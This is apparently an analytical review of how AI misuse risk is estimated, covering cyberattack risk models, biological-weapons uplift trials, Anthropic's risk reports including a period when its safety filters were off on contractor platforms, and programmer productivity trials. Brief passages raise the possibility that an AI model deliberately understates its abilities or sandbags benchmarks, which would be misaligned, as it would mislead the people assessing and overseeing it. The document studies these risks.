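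The expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. One reason was that the estimators thought current AI would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The other was that the calculation can produce a lower average when an estimate's range narrows, even if its most likely value stays the same. Suppose the most likely number of groups is 10 with or without AI, but the range narrows from 1 to 40 without AI to 8 to 12 with it. The average drops from 13.5 to 10, so AI seems to reduce the threat by about a quarter even though the estimator has only become more certain.

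Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The results are also out of date, because they describe AI models from more than a year ago. Even then, the researchers thought they were understating the best performance on BountyBench, because its public ranking had no results for newer models.

### AI models as simulated experts

Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only the ransomware scenario. For the other eight, SaferAI simulated experts by instructing copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five kinds of specialist, including a malware analyst, a threat intelligence analyst and a network defence specialist. Each copy analysed the benchmark task, estimated a range, criticised its own estimate and gave a final answer. A human expert then looked through the answers for implausible values.

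SaferAI compared human and simulated answers on the ransomware scenario. The simulated probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average and never more than 15 percent away, but the simulated quantities were up to 70 percent lower. These gaps multiply when the estimates are combined into a total. If simulated experts put the number of groups, the attempts and the damage each 55 percent below the human figures, their total is about one-eleventh of the human total, even if they agree exactly about the probability of success. In SaferAI's results, some human estimates of the increase in total risk were more than ten times the simulated ones.

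In the state-of-the-art setting, the human experts were asked about a weaker AI, as measured by Cybench, but still expected more damage than the simulated experts did. The benchmark task that represented current AI had taken the fastest human team 11 minutes in the questions for human experts and 43 minutes in those for simulated experts.

The close match on probabilities is also weaker evidence of agreement than it appears, because everyone started from the same baseline and most believed that AI would help attackers. If a step already succeeds 80 percent of the time, two people who expect some improvement can differ by at most 20 percentage points. If both picked a number between 80 and 100 at random, they would be less than 7 points apart on average. Human and simulated experts disagreed on the quantities, which are a better test of agreement because they have no such ceiling.

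Even exact agreement would have been weak support for the estimates. Both groups saw the same scenario, the same baseline figures and the same benchmark tasks. If success on Cybench is a poor guide to attacks on real companies, or if the baseline is wrong, both groups' estimates will be wrong in the same way. Agreement could show that the simulated experts imitate human judgement well, which could save time, but it would not be independent evidence that the judgement is right.

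One AI model plays all five roles, so they are not independent sources either. Their answers varied less than the human experts' did, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the roles may have been too similar. In another check, estimates based on Cybench and on BountyBench stayed within 3.6 percentage points of each other when the same simulated experts used both. This shows that the simulated experts are consistent, but they could be making the same errors with both benchmarks.

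Jackson and colleagues are also concerned about circularity, since the tool that estimates the risk comes from the same technology as the systems under assessment. In SaferAI's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 both supplied the Cybench score that defined current AI and estimated what criminals could do with an AI at that level. An AI that misjudged its own usefulness to attackers, or deliberately understated it, would bias all eight scenarios that have no human estimates.

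### When steps succeed or fail together

A risk model with several steps also needs an assumption about how the steps are related. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds about 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵). If the steps either all succeed or all fail, the attack succeeds 50 percent of the time, which is 16 times as often.

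Most real attacks probably lie between these extremes. Suppose half of all companies are poorly defended, so each step works against them 90 percent of the time, and the other half are well defended, so each step works 10 percent of the time. Each step still has a 50 percent chance overall, but the whole attack now succeeds about 30 percent of the time. An attacker who has completed one step has probably found a weak target, so the next step is much more likely to work.

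Assuming independence can make a risk look too small when an attacker needs every step to succeed, and too large when any one of several routes is enough. With two alternative routes that each work half the time, at least one works 75 percent of the time if they are independent, but only 50 percent of the time if both depend on the same weakness.

SaferAI deals with part of this problem by asking for conditional probabilities. Experts estimate the chance that a step succeeds given that the attack has reached that step, and multiplying these estimates is correct even when the steps are related. In the example, the chance of completing the second step after the first is 82 percent. An expert who instead thinks of an average company and answers 50 percent will repeat the mistake.

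More criminals will probably attempt attacks if the attacks become more likely to succeed, but Murray and colleagues do not model this link either. They also assume that the benchmark results are accurate. If testers failed to draw out an AI model's full abilities, or if the model deliberately did badly, the estimated risk would be too low in every scenario, so adding more scenarios would not average the error out. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would outweigh every other source of uncertainty in their risk models if they included it.

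Nuclear engineers faced the same problem in the 1970s. According to Jackson and colleagues, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale attempt to calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure by breaking it into smaller events. A reactor has several safety systems, but one event can disable several of them at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. An estimate that assumes the systems fail independently can therefore make a serious accident look much too unlikely. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to cables that served several safety systems.

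The study did try to allow for such failures. When it was unclear how closely two failures were linked, the study sometimes used the geometric mean of the probabilities for full independence and full dependence. For the five-step attack, this would give 12.5 percent, the square root of 0.031 × 0.5. This figure is a convenient compromise that isn't based on facts about reactors or attackers.

In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis supported the study's basic method but could not tell whether its accident probabilities were too high or too low. The group concluded that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty, citing, among other reasons, poor data and the difficulty of putting numbers on common-cause failures. The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary the following January. Similarly, an AI risk model's range will be too narrow if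 it includes experts' doubts about each factor but not doubts about how the factors are connected.

### Bayesian networks for risk thresholds

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have proposed a method that gives these connections a larger role by using a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each box is an uncertain event or quantity and the arrows show which boxes depend on which. SaferAI also draws its risk models as Bayesian networks, but mainly to calculate the damage from one chain of steps. The Berkeley method, as Jackson and colleagues describe it, represents the wider system, including defenders, and is meant to determine whether the risk has crossed a threshold that should trigger a pause or an audit.

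In a small invented network for the hospital attack, the chance of a serious attack within a year depends on whether AI gives attackers substantial help and whether hospitals have weak defences.

| | Weak defences | Strong defences |
|---|---|---|
| AI gives substantial help | 20% | 8% |
| AI gives little help | 6% | 2% |

If there is a 40 percent chance that AI gives substantial help and a 50 percent chance that defences are weak, the overall probability of an attack is 8 percent. If an uplift study then raised the probability of substantial help to 80 percent, the risk would rise to 12 percent, crossing a threshold of 10 percent. If hospitals responded by improving their security until the chance of weak defences was 20 percent, the risk would fall to about 9 percent. SaferAI's models couldn't show this last change, because they don't include defenders' responses to AI.

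A Bayesian network requires more estimates. A yes-or-no event that depends on two others needs four probabilities, as in the table. With five causes it needs 32, and with ten, 1,024. Experts would have to supply most of these for situations that nobody has observed. A standard Bayesian network also has no loops, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

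### A survey about AI-enabled worms

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, modelled a rarer and more destructive type of attack in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2025). The paper examined worms, which are malicious programs that spread between computers by themselves, and focused on those that destroy data, such as WannaCry and NotPetya. It divided the risk into attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the damage that would follow, and drew on past cases and a small pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters.

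In this model, the main obstacle for attackers is that they need a kind of software exploit few people can develop. If AI allowed a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop such exploits, the additional damage would plausibly be billions of dollars a year. Survey respondents also gave estimates for a world in which this capability was widely available. In that world, their median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage during 2026 was roughly three times as high. Their median estimate of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

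These estimates assume that AI has the capability and that many people can use it. Suppose the probability of a $10 billion worm is 5 percent without the capability and 15 percent with it. If the capability has only a 10 percent chance of becoming widely available, the overall probability is 6 percent. Developers therefore need to test whether their models have the capability, as Halstead and Righetti also conclude. Halstead and Righetti's respondents disagreed about which release and safeguard policies would reduce the risk most.

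Asking directly about a $10 billion event has an advantage over SaferAI's approach of asking experts for averages, because people estimating an average find it hard to allow for very rare, very large losses. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates total risk where such losses matter, and they recommend modelling these losses separately.

### Whether convergence between risk models raises confidence

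In a September 2026 workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues argue that AI risk assessment should use several risk models instead of looking for a single best one. They write that when models built on different assumptions give similar estimates, confidence in those estimates increases, and when the estimates differ, the difference shows which assumptions matter. The lead authors on both SaferAI's and Berkeley's approaches helped write the paper.

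They compare this with weather forecasting, where researchers average several models and give more weight to those that have predicted better. AI risk models have no record of past predictions, so nobody can tell whether a model should get more weight, or whether several similar models should together count as one.

The argument also depends on how much the models differ. SaferAI's, Berkeley's and GovAI's approaches have different structures, but they have several things in common:

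- All of them depend on expert judgement to get from an AI capability to harm.
- SaferAI and GovAI calculate risk on the assumption that attackers can actually use the capability. SaferAI leaves out developers' safeguards altogether.
- SaferAI and GovAI both rely on past attacks, so both could miss a new kind of attack that only AI makes possible.
- The groups advise one another. SaferAI thanks both Halstead and Righetti for advice or review, and SaferAI and Berkeley researchers wrote the workshop paper together.

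Consulting other specialists is good practice and may well have improved the models, but it could also have introduced a mistaken belief common among these specialists into every model.

SaferAI's nine risk models share even more with each other, since all use the same two benchmarks. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this is a narrow base. One benchmark per factor can't capture every relevant ability, and neither benchmark tests social engineering, which means manipulating people into helping an attacker. The largest reported increase in risk, for amateur phishing, depends heavily on social engineering, so the simulated experts had to guess how well an AI would deceive people from how well it solved technical tasks. The seven scenarios in which AI increased the risk are therefore far from seven independent findings.

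So far, these studies offer little agreement to assess. SaferAI's human and simulated experts used the same risk model and still disagreed about the total by a factor of ten or more. GovAI's figures are for worms, which SaferAI's nine scenarios don't include, and the Berkeley proposal is mainly a method for setting thresholds. A fair test would give two groups the same scenario, let each build its own model from different data, and keep the groups from communicating until both had finished.

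Agreement between models is more convincing when they agree on a ranking. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models can give very different figures for yearly damage and still agree on which of three countermeasures would help most. Suppose one countermeasure prevents 30 percent of successful attacks and another prevents 10 percent. If every model overestimates the damage per attack tenfold, their totals will be far too high, but they will still rank the first countermeasure above the second. The ranking can still be wrong if the models omit the same factor. For example, two models that omit defenders' responses might both give the top rank to a countermeasure that attackers would soon learn to avoid.

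Murray and colleagues accept that two methods can agree and both be wrong, and they want to test their models against events. One plan is to publish predictions before an uplift study starts. If a risk model predicts that AI raises the success rate of one step from 50 to 70 percent, but volunteers with AI do hardly better than volunteers without it, the researchers would have good reason to revise that factor. But such a study can check only the probabilities, and the estimates differed most for the number of attackers, the number of attempts they make and the damage.

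Those quantities need data on real attackers. One of SaferAI's models predicts a substantial rise in ransomware attacks per group once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and the researchers think security companies could detect it. But it would be hard to tell how much of a rise AI had caused, because the available AI models, the attackers and the defences would all have changed by then.

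## Biological weapons risk: benchmarks, expert forecasts and laboratory trials

SaferAI's experts had to guess how benchmark scores translate into successful cyberattacks. For biological weapons, researchers have tested part of the equivalent link by comparing novices with and without AI help. The main worry is that AI could enable people with little training to cause an epidemic. AI models beat most expert virologists on a written test, and novices do far better on similar questions when they use the models. But in the largest laboratory trial, novices with AI were no more likely to finish the main tasks than novices without it.

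### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test covers how to solve practical problems in virology laboratories. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, and the Center for AI Safety developed its 322 multiple-choice questions with 57 virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) explains that each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts as correct only if it picks out every true one. Random guessing would succeed one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 1,024 with ten. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues.

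The experts' average score was 22.1 percent, and the best model at the time outperformed 94 percent of them, even on questions in their own specialities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, gives scores of 48.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 39.7 percent for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Some developers run only the questions without images. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses 107 such questions, on which experts scored 21.1 percent, and warns that results on these questions don't apply to the whole test.

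The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. It measures knowledge that would be useful to an attacker, but not whether anyone could carry out an attack from start to finish. It also no longer distinguishes more dangerous models from less dangerous ones. All the models in Anthropic's comparison beat the experts, including some that the company considers too weak to need its stronger safeguards. Outscoring expert virologists therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence that a new model is dangerous, and Anthropic now reports the score only to track the trend.

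### A forecast that starts from the benchmark

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028. The median expert said 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI had certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. That increase of 1.2 percentage points corresponds to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year.

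The forecast takes the benchmark result as its input, so combining the two is chaining, and neither confirms the other. An assessor might still present them as two sources that both point to a serious risk. The experts estimated only how likely an epidemic would be, given the test score. If the test is a poor guide to what a novice could do, the 1.5 percent figure will be wrong too.

Most of the experts expected AI to reach these capabilities between 2030 and 2040, but OpenAI's o3 model could already match top virologists on the test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Whether the risk estimate should now rise to 1.5 percent depends on what the experts had in mind. An expert who expected AI to pass the test in 2035 was probably imagining a model that had also improved at many other tasks,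 such as guiding a beginner through months of work. The early pass could mean that AI is advancing faster than the experts thought, or that the test is easier than they thought. Only the first would justify the higher estimate.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* bases its risk model on a measure closer to an attacker's abilities, the share of science graduates who can make a pathogen as complex as influenza. It models what would happen if AI raised that share by 10 percentage points and also helped those graduates plan an attack. An experiment with people can come closer to measuring that share than a multiple-choice test can.

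### Novices with written tasks

Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices problems from eight biology benchmarks, allowing up to 13 hours for some of them. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also outperformed experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores.

The Virology Capabilities Test was one of the eight task sets, and several others used the same kind of question. A novice can do well on such questions by passing on the model's answers, so the novices' large gain partly measures the models' benchmark performance a second time. The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. The study still adds evidence that people without training can obtain much of this knowledge, and that safeguards did little to stop them. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty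 getting information with potential for misuse.

Anthropic ran a trial with a more realistic task, giving participants two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Consultants from Deloitte graded the plans. The group without Anthropic's models scored 25 percent, and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent, or 2.53 times as much. But every participant's plan contained critical failures. Plans with a higher average score may therefore be better in most respects and still not work, since one critical failure is enough to stop an attacker.

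### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a real laboratory. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use both the internet and AI. The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

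The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They attempted five tasks that together served as a proxy for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Staff who judged the results didn't know which participants could use AI.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval where given) |
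|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

Cell culture, one of the core tasks, means keeping cells alive and growing outside the body. The difference for all participants narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, while the difference for regular attenders met it. The result for regular attenders is less reliable than its significance suggests, because the researchers tested several outcomes and people who keep attending may differ from those who drop out. However, the two groups being compared lost nearly the same number of people, 13 and 12.

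Other secondary results also favoured AI. Participants with AI succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier than those without it. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They fitted a statistical model to all five tasks, which gave an 85.5 percent probability that AI helps with a typical task of this kind. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the outcome they had registered in advance.

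### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no effect"

A result is not statistically significant if chance alone could easily have produced it. A trial can give such a result because AI has no effect or because the trial is too small to detect one. Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. There were only nine successes in the whole trial, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

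They calculated that the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting one that tripled them. The chance of a non-significant result was therefore 64 percent if AI doubled the odds, 27 percent if it tripled them, and about 95 percent if it had no effect. The likelihood ratio in favour of "no effect" is only about 1.5 compared with "doubled odds" (0.95 / 0.64), and 3.5 compared with "tripled odds" (0.95 / 0.27). The trial is moderate evidence against a very large effect and weak evidence against a modest one.

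The trial is more informative about how many people became able to do the work. The AI group's completion rate was 1.4 percentage points lower, and a standard calculation from the counts gives an interval from about 10 points lower to 7 points higher. This interval excludes the 10-point rise used in the bioterrorism risk model. However, the trial's tasks were simpler than making a dangerous pathogen, and Active Site supplied the laboratory. A determined attacker might also spend much longer than the trial's eight weeks.

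Experts and superforecasters surveyed before the results had expected more participants to finish, predicting 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters' predictions were more accurate than those of experts in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their estimates also moved closer together, but this may partly reflect imitation, because they had seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial results.

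The same forecasters said that the risk of an outbreak would double if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. In the 2025 study, the assumption about benchmark performance and other capabilities multiplied the estimated risk by five. Oddly, a large gain in a real laboratory would raise the estimate less than success on a test. The two studies asked different questions, and the earlier one may have made people think of a much more capable AI, but the gap between the multipliers is a reason not to treat either as precise.

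### Explanations for the clash

A common explanation is that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill, which people can't learn from text. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this view. But cell culture, which experts had expected to be hard for this reason, had a high success rate in both groups and showed the clearest benefit from AI. The models were least reliable in a task that required analysing DNA sequences, often giving wrong answers. That is a failure of knowledge, which a better model might avoid.

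The age of the models can't explain why the trials disagree, because Zhang and colleagues used models from the same period, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Age does affect how far the laboratory result applies today. Developers have released several generations of models since August 2025, and newer models may no longer make the same errors with DNA sequences.

Low statistical power explains why the main result was inconclusive, but it probably doesn't account for the whole gap between the laboratory and written results. The estimate from all five laboratory tasks has an upper limit of 2.62, just below the written study's lower limit of 2.63. The comparison is rough because the laboratory trial measured completion of physical tasks, while the written study measured accuracy on questions. It still suggests that AI helps less with laboratory work than with written questions.

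Participants may also have used the AI badly. In the written study, models alone often beat novices with AI, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give. In the laboratory, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can show a problem that a beginner wouldn't know how to describe. However, participants who used AI more were not clearly more successful at cell culture. This is evidence against poor use as an explanation, but it isn't conclusive, because people who are struggling may ask more questions, and the amount of use is a poor measure of its quality.

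If hands-on skill is the main obstacle, novices will benefit only slowly from better models. If the main obstacles are wrong answers from the models and poor use of them, the benefit could grow quickly as models improve and people get used to them. A trial that gave some participants a newer model and others extra training in using AI could distinguish between these explanations. Active Site plans follow-up trials, but in August 2026 Anthropic was still citing the 1.42-fold estimate from the 2025 models, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

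### SecureBio's hierarchy of evidence

An assessor who has to choose between these results might want a ranking of evidence types. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* proposes one with four tiers, from weakest to strongest:

1. theoretical arguments
2. benchmarks and other tests of AI models
3. uplift studies in real laboratories
4. actual incidents and near misses

SecureBio, which helped create the virology test, defends benchmarks mainly on cost. A benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and much less to run on each new model. A sufficiently large laboratory trial costs millions, and its results may be out of date within months. Benchmarks can also rule out a danger, because a model that clearly lacks the relevant knowledge is unlikely to be much help to an attacker. They can do so only if testers have drawn out the model's full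 abilities, and the virology test can no longer rule out the danger for models that beat the experts.

The proposal's most useful idea is to look for "correlates of uplift", analogous to the blood measurements that researchers use to predict whether a vaccine will protect people. If logs from a laboratory trial show that participants failed because a model gave bad advice at a particular step, researchers could write benchmark questions about that step and check whether newer models answer them correctly. They could then use a few expensive trials to design cheap tests for every new model.

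Vaccine researchers can check such a measurement against many trials. This field has only one large laboratory trial, so nobody can yet say which benchmark scores predict success. Relying on an unchecked measurement can mislead, as it did with hormone therapy, which improved women's cholesterol levels without protecting their hearts. A commenter on SecureBio's proposal also points out that it takes many assumptions to get from a model's bad answer to a participant's failure. The participant might have failed anyway.

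Another commenter argues that a positive trial wouldn't go out of date, since later models would presumably be at least as capable, and the question would become whether safeguards work. That seems right, but a null result like Hong and colleagues' can go out of date with the next model.

The ranking is also a poor guide to the quality of a particular study. SecureBio itself warns that readers may take a badly designed trial as evidence of no risk, even though the trial could not have detected a risk. A small trial in the third tier can be weaker evidence than a good benchmark in the second. A ranking also doesn't show how to combine results on different questions.

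Evidence from incidents, in the top tier, also has limits. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* that between December 2025 and August 2026 Anthropic caught people seeking its models' help with biology that might have contributed to a weapon. One request, which the company blocked, was for help with a grant application to fund work on making a virus more dangerous. The people were scientists, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026), so the cases are poor evidence about novices. We also can't tell from a blocked request how much the help would have mattered. SecureBio expects the first successful offenders to be people who were almost capable already, which would make it very hard to prove that AI made the difference.

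### What practitioners say about uplift studies

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 specialists who had run or were running uplift studies. They identified nine problems and judged how specific each one is to AI. The most specific is that the AI system being tested can change during the study. This happened in both of the main biology studies. Hong and colleagues' participants received GPT-5 partway through, and Claude Opus 4 came out when Zhang and colleagues had collected about half their data.

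Finding a comparison group without AI is also becoming harder as companies build it into search engines and other everyday tools. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools for the internet group, but four of its 76 members still reported using them occasionally for study. Excluding those four did not change the conclusions. Even a comparison group completely cut off from AI would resemble fewer and fewer people. Participants also know whether they have AI, and their expectations may affect how hard they try.

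As in medical trials, the recruits may also differ from the people of interest, and university students who volunteer for paid research may be a poor guide to how terrorists would perform. Researchers didn't expect to publish three of the 16 studies discussed in the interviews, for security or commercial reasons. If alarming results are more likely to stay secret, the published studies will understate how much AI helps attackers.

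The interviews don't independently check the laboratory trial, since Hong and another member of that trial's team helped write the paper. The specialists also knew one another, and only one worked at an AI company. Their agreement about what goes wrong is useful as experienced advice, but it doesn't show how much each problem distorts the results.

### How Anthropic reaches a rating

Anthropic treats known chemical and biological weapons as a separate risk from novel ones that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. A model reaches the threshold for known weapons if it can "significantly help" people who have basic technical training to make or obtain these weapons and use them.

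The February *Risk Report* lists the evidence for this threshold in a table. The main results for the more capable models were as follows.

| Evidence | Result | Anthropic's reference point |
|---|---|---|
| Two-day planning trial | 2.53 times the control group's score | 2.8 times |
| Two long virology tasks | 0.89 and 0.91 | 0.8 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 48.3% | Experts: 22.1% |
| Four other biology benchmarks | Above the human level on all four | Human level |
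| Expert red-teaming | Substantially more risk at some stages, with critical errors | None stated |

The types of evidence conflict, since the planning trial fell short of its threshold while scores on the virology tasks exceeded theirs. The planning result is also uncertain. Anthropic gives the AI group's score as 63 percent, plus or minus 13 points, or from two to about three times the control group's score. That range includes the 2.8-fold threshold, even without allowing for uncertainty in the control group's score.

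The results also come from different models. Anthropic ran the planning trial and the red-teaming on Claude Opus 4 and did not repeat them for the newer Opus 4.6, the model the report focuses on. Anthropic reserves these expensive studies for weaker models, to decide whether they can do without the stronger safeguards, and assumes that its best models need those safeguards. This is a sensible way to handle conflicting evidence when a missed danger would do far more harm than a false alarm, but it means that nobody measured how much the most capable model helps people.

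Anthropic was highly uncertain whether Opus 4.6 met the threshold but concluded that it might. It still rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible". The rating could be this low because it describes the risk that remains after safeguards, chiefly filters that monitor conversations and block dangerous biology. As long as those filters worked, it mattered less whether the model met the threshold.

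For novel weapons, the types of evidence conflicted more sharply. On a test of creative biology, Opus 4.6 scored 0.60 and people with doctorates scored 0.14. In a trial, experts with doctorates wrote a protocol for a difficult virus with AI help. Their protocols averaged 5.6 critical failures, well above the 1.8 that Anthropic required to rule out the danger. Anthropic described the creative test as a weak signal and concluded that the model was below the threshold. It rated this risk "low", with substantial uncertainty.

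Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons in its August *Risk Report* (2026), from AI that could "significantly help" attackers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic accepts in the August report that its models may give relevant attackers significant help, but finds that they don't meet the new threshold. On the same evidence, the models might therefore have met the old one. Mowshowitz accepts that substituting for experts is a reasonable main concern, but he objects to considering only that route and wants much stronger justification for relaxing a threshold that a model is about to reach.

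The word "low" also covers a very wide range. As Mowshowitz describes the August report, it gives each potential attacker a 1 to 10 percent chance of trying to develop such a weapon, each attempt a 1 to 10 percent chance of success, and a successful weapon a 5 to 20 percent chance of use within a decade. With ten potential attackers, the low figures multiply to 1 in 20,000 per decade and the high figures to 1 in 50, a 400-fold difference. These results match the ends of the range he reports. He considers even the high figures too low, partly because Anthropic itself refers to credible evidence of secret weapons programmes.

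### The filters that were not running

The February rating for known weapons assumed that Anthropic's filters covered its most capable models, apart from exemptions for vetted users. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, those filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and test the company's models. About 50,000 people had access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody reviewing the logs could have noticed.

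Anthropic had several kinds of evidence that its safeguards worked. More than 100 outside hackers a month tried to defeat the filters in return for rewards. Contractors searched the internet for published ways around them, and automatic tests sent identical prompts through three of the company's services to check that each blocked the same content. All these checks examined places where the filters were running, so no number of further successes would have revealed a place where they were missing. In its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

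Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model without filters would add 0.5 percentage points to the yearly risk of an epidemic, and that filters stop 95 percent of attackers. The added risk is then 0.025 points. If one attacker in ten can reach the model by a route without filters, the added risk rises to 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 0.07 points. That is almost three times as much, although the model and its benchmark scores are the same.

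After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises, in which contractors deliberately asked dangerous questions. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations had potential for both good and harmful use.

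Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. The review supports this, but not conclusively. If 30 randomly chosen conversations contain no misuse, as many as one in ten of the 378 could still contain some. Staff could reduce this uncertainty by reading the other 348, but they would also need to read a sample of the conversations that Sonnet 5 didn't flag to find out how much it missed. Anthropic also acknowledges that an attacker could probably have got hired by one of its vendors as a red-teamer, and such a person's questions would have looked like part of the job.

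Anthropic now rates the risk that its models posed in February as "low" instead of "very low". In August it rated the current risk from biological weapons as low but not negligible, according to Mowshowitz. The company had found no evidence of harm and had closed the gap, but it took the discovery as a sign that its safeguards probably had other faults it didn't know about. This response was reasonable because the February rating depended much more on the filters than on any measurement of what the models could do.

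## Automated AI research: a staff survey, benchmarks and a productivity trial

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* also rated the risk that AI will automate research and development, including the development of better AI. If AI research sped up sharply, many other dangers could arrive before governments and companies had prepared for them. Assessing this risk requires knowing how much AI already speeds up technical work, and a 2025 trial showed how misleading the answers can be when the people who do that work are asked.

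### Programmers who thought AI had made them faster

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 programmers, who did 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most programmers used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

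Before they started, the programmers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24 percent. Afterwards, they believed it had cut the time by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer with AI than without it.

Economists and AI researchers had also predicted a speed-up. Their agreement with the programmers was weak evidence because all three groups had probably relied on the same information, such as benchmark scores, demonstrations and other users' enthusiasm. Little of it concerned experts working on code they already knew well. The three groups would probably have predicted a speed-up whether or not AI helped such experts, so the likelihood ratio of their agreement was close to 1.

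The programmers may have based their later estimate on what they had already expected. The estimate looks more independent because by then they had used the tools under the trial's conditions, but each had done only about 15 tasks. Programming tasks vary so much in length that nobody could tell from so few how long the same work would have taken without AI.

The trial was small, and the confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2 to 39 percent. Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the trial that might explain the slowdown, including the projects' quality standards and the programmers' experience with AI tools. The choice of tasks may also have mattered. One participant writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that they held back important or daunting tasks because they might have had to do them without AI. They also left out large, open-ended work, where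 they thought AI might have helped more.

### The follow-up experiment

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. It published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026).

| Programmers | Effect of AI on time per task | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of the same people in the second | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
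| 47 new recruits in the second | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new intervals include zero effect. METR thinks AI probably did make programmers faster by early 2026, but it considers its data very weak evidence of how much. More programmers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

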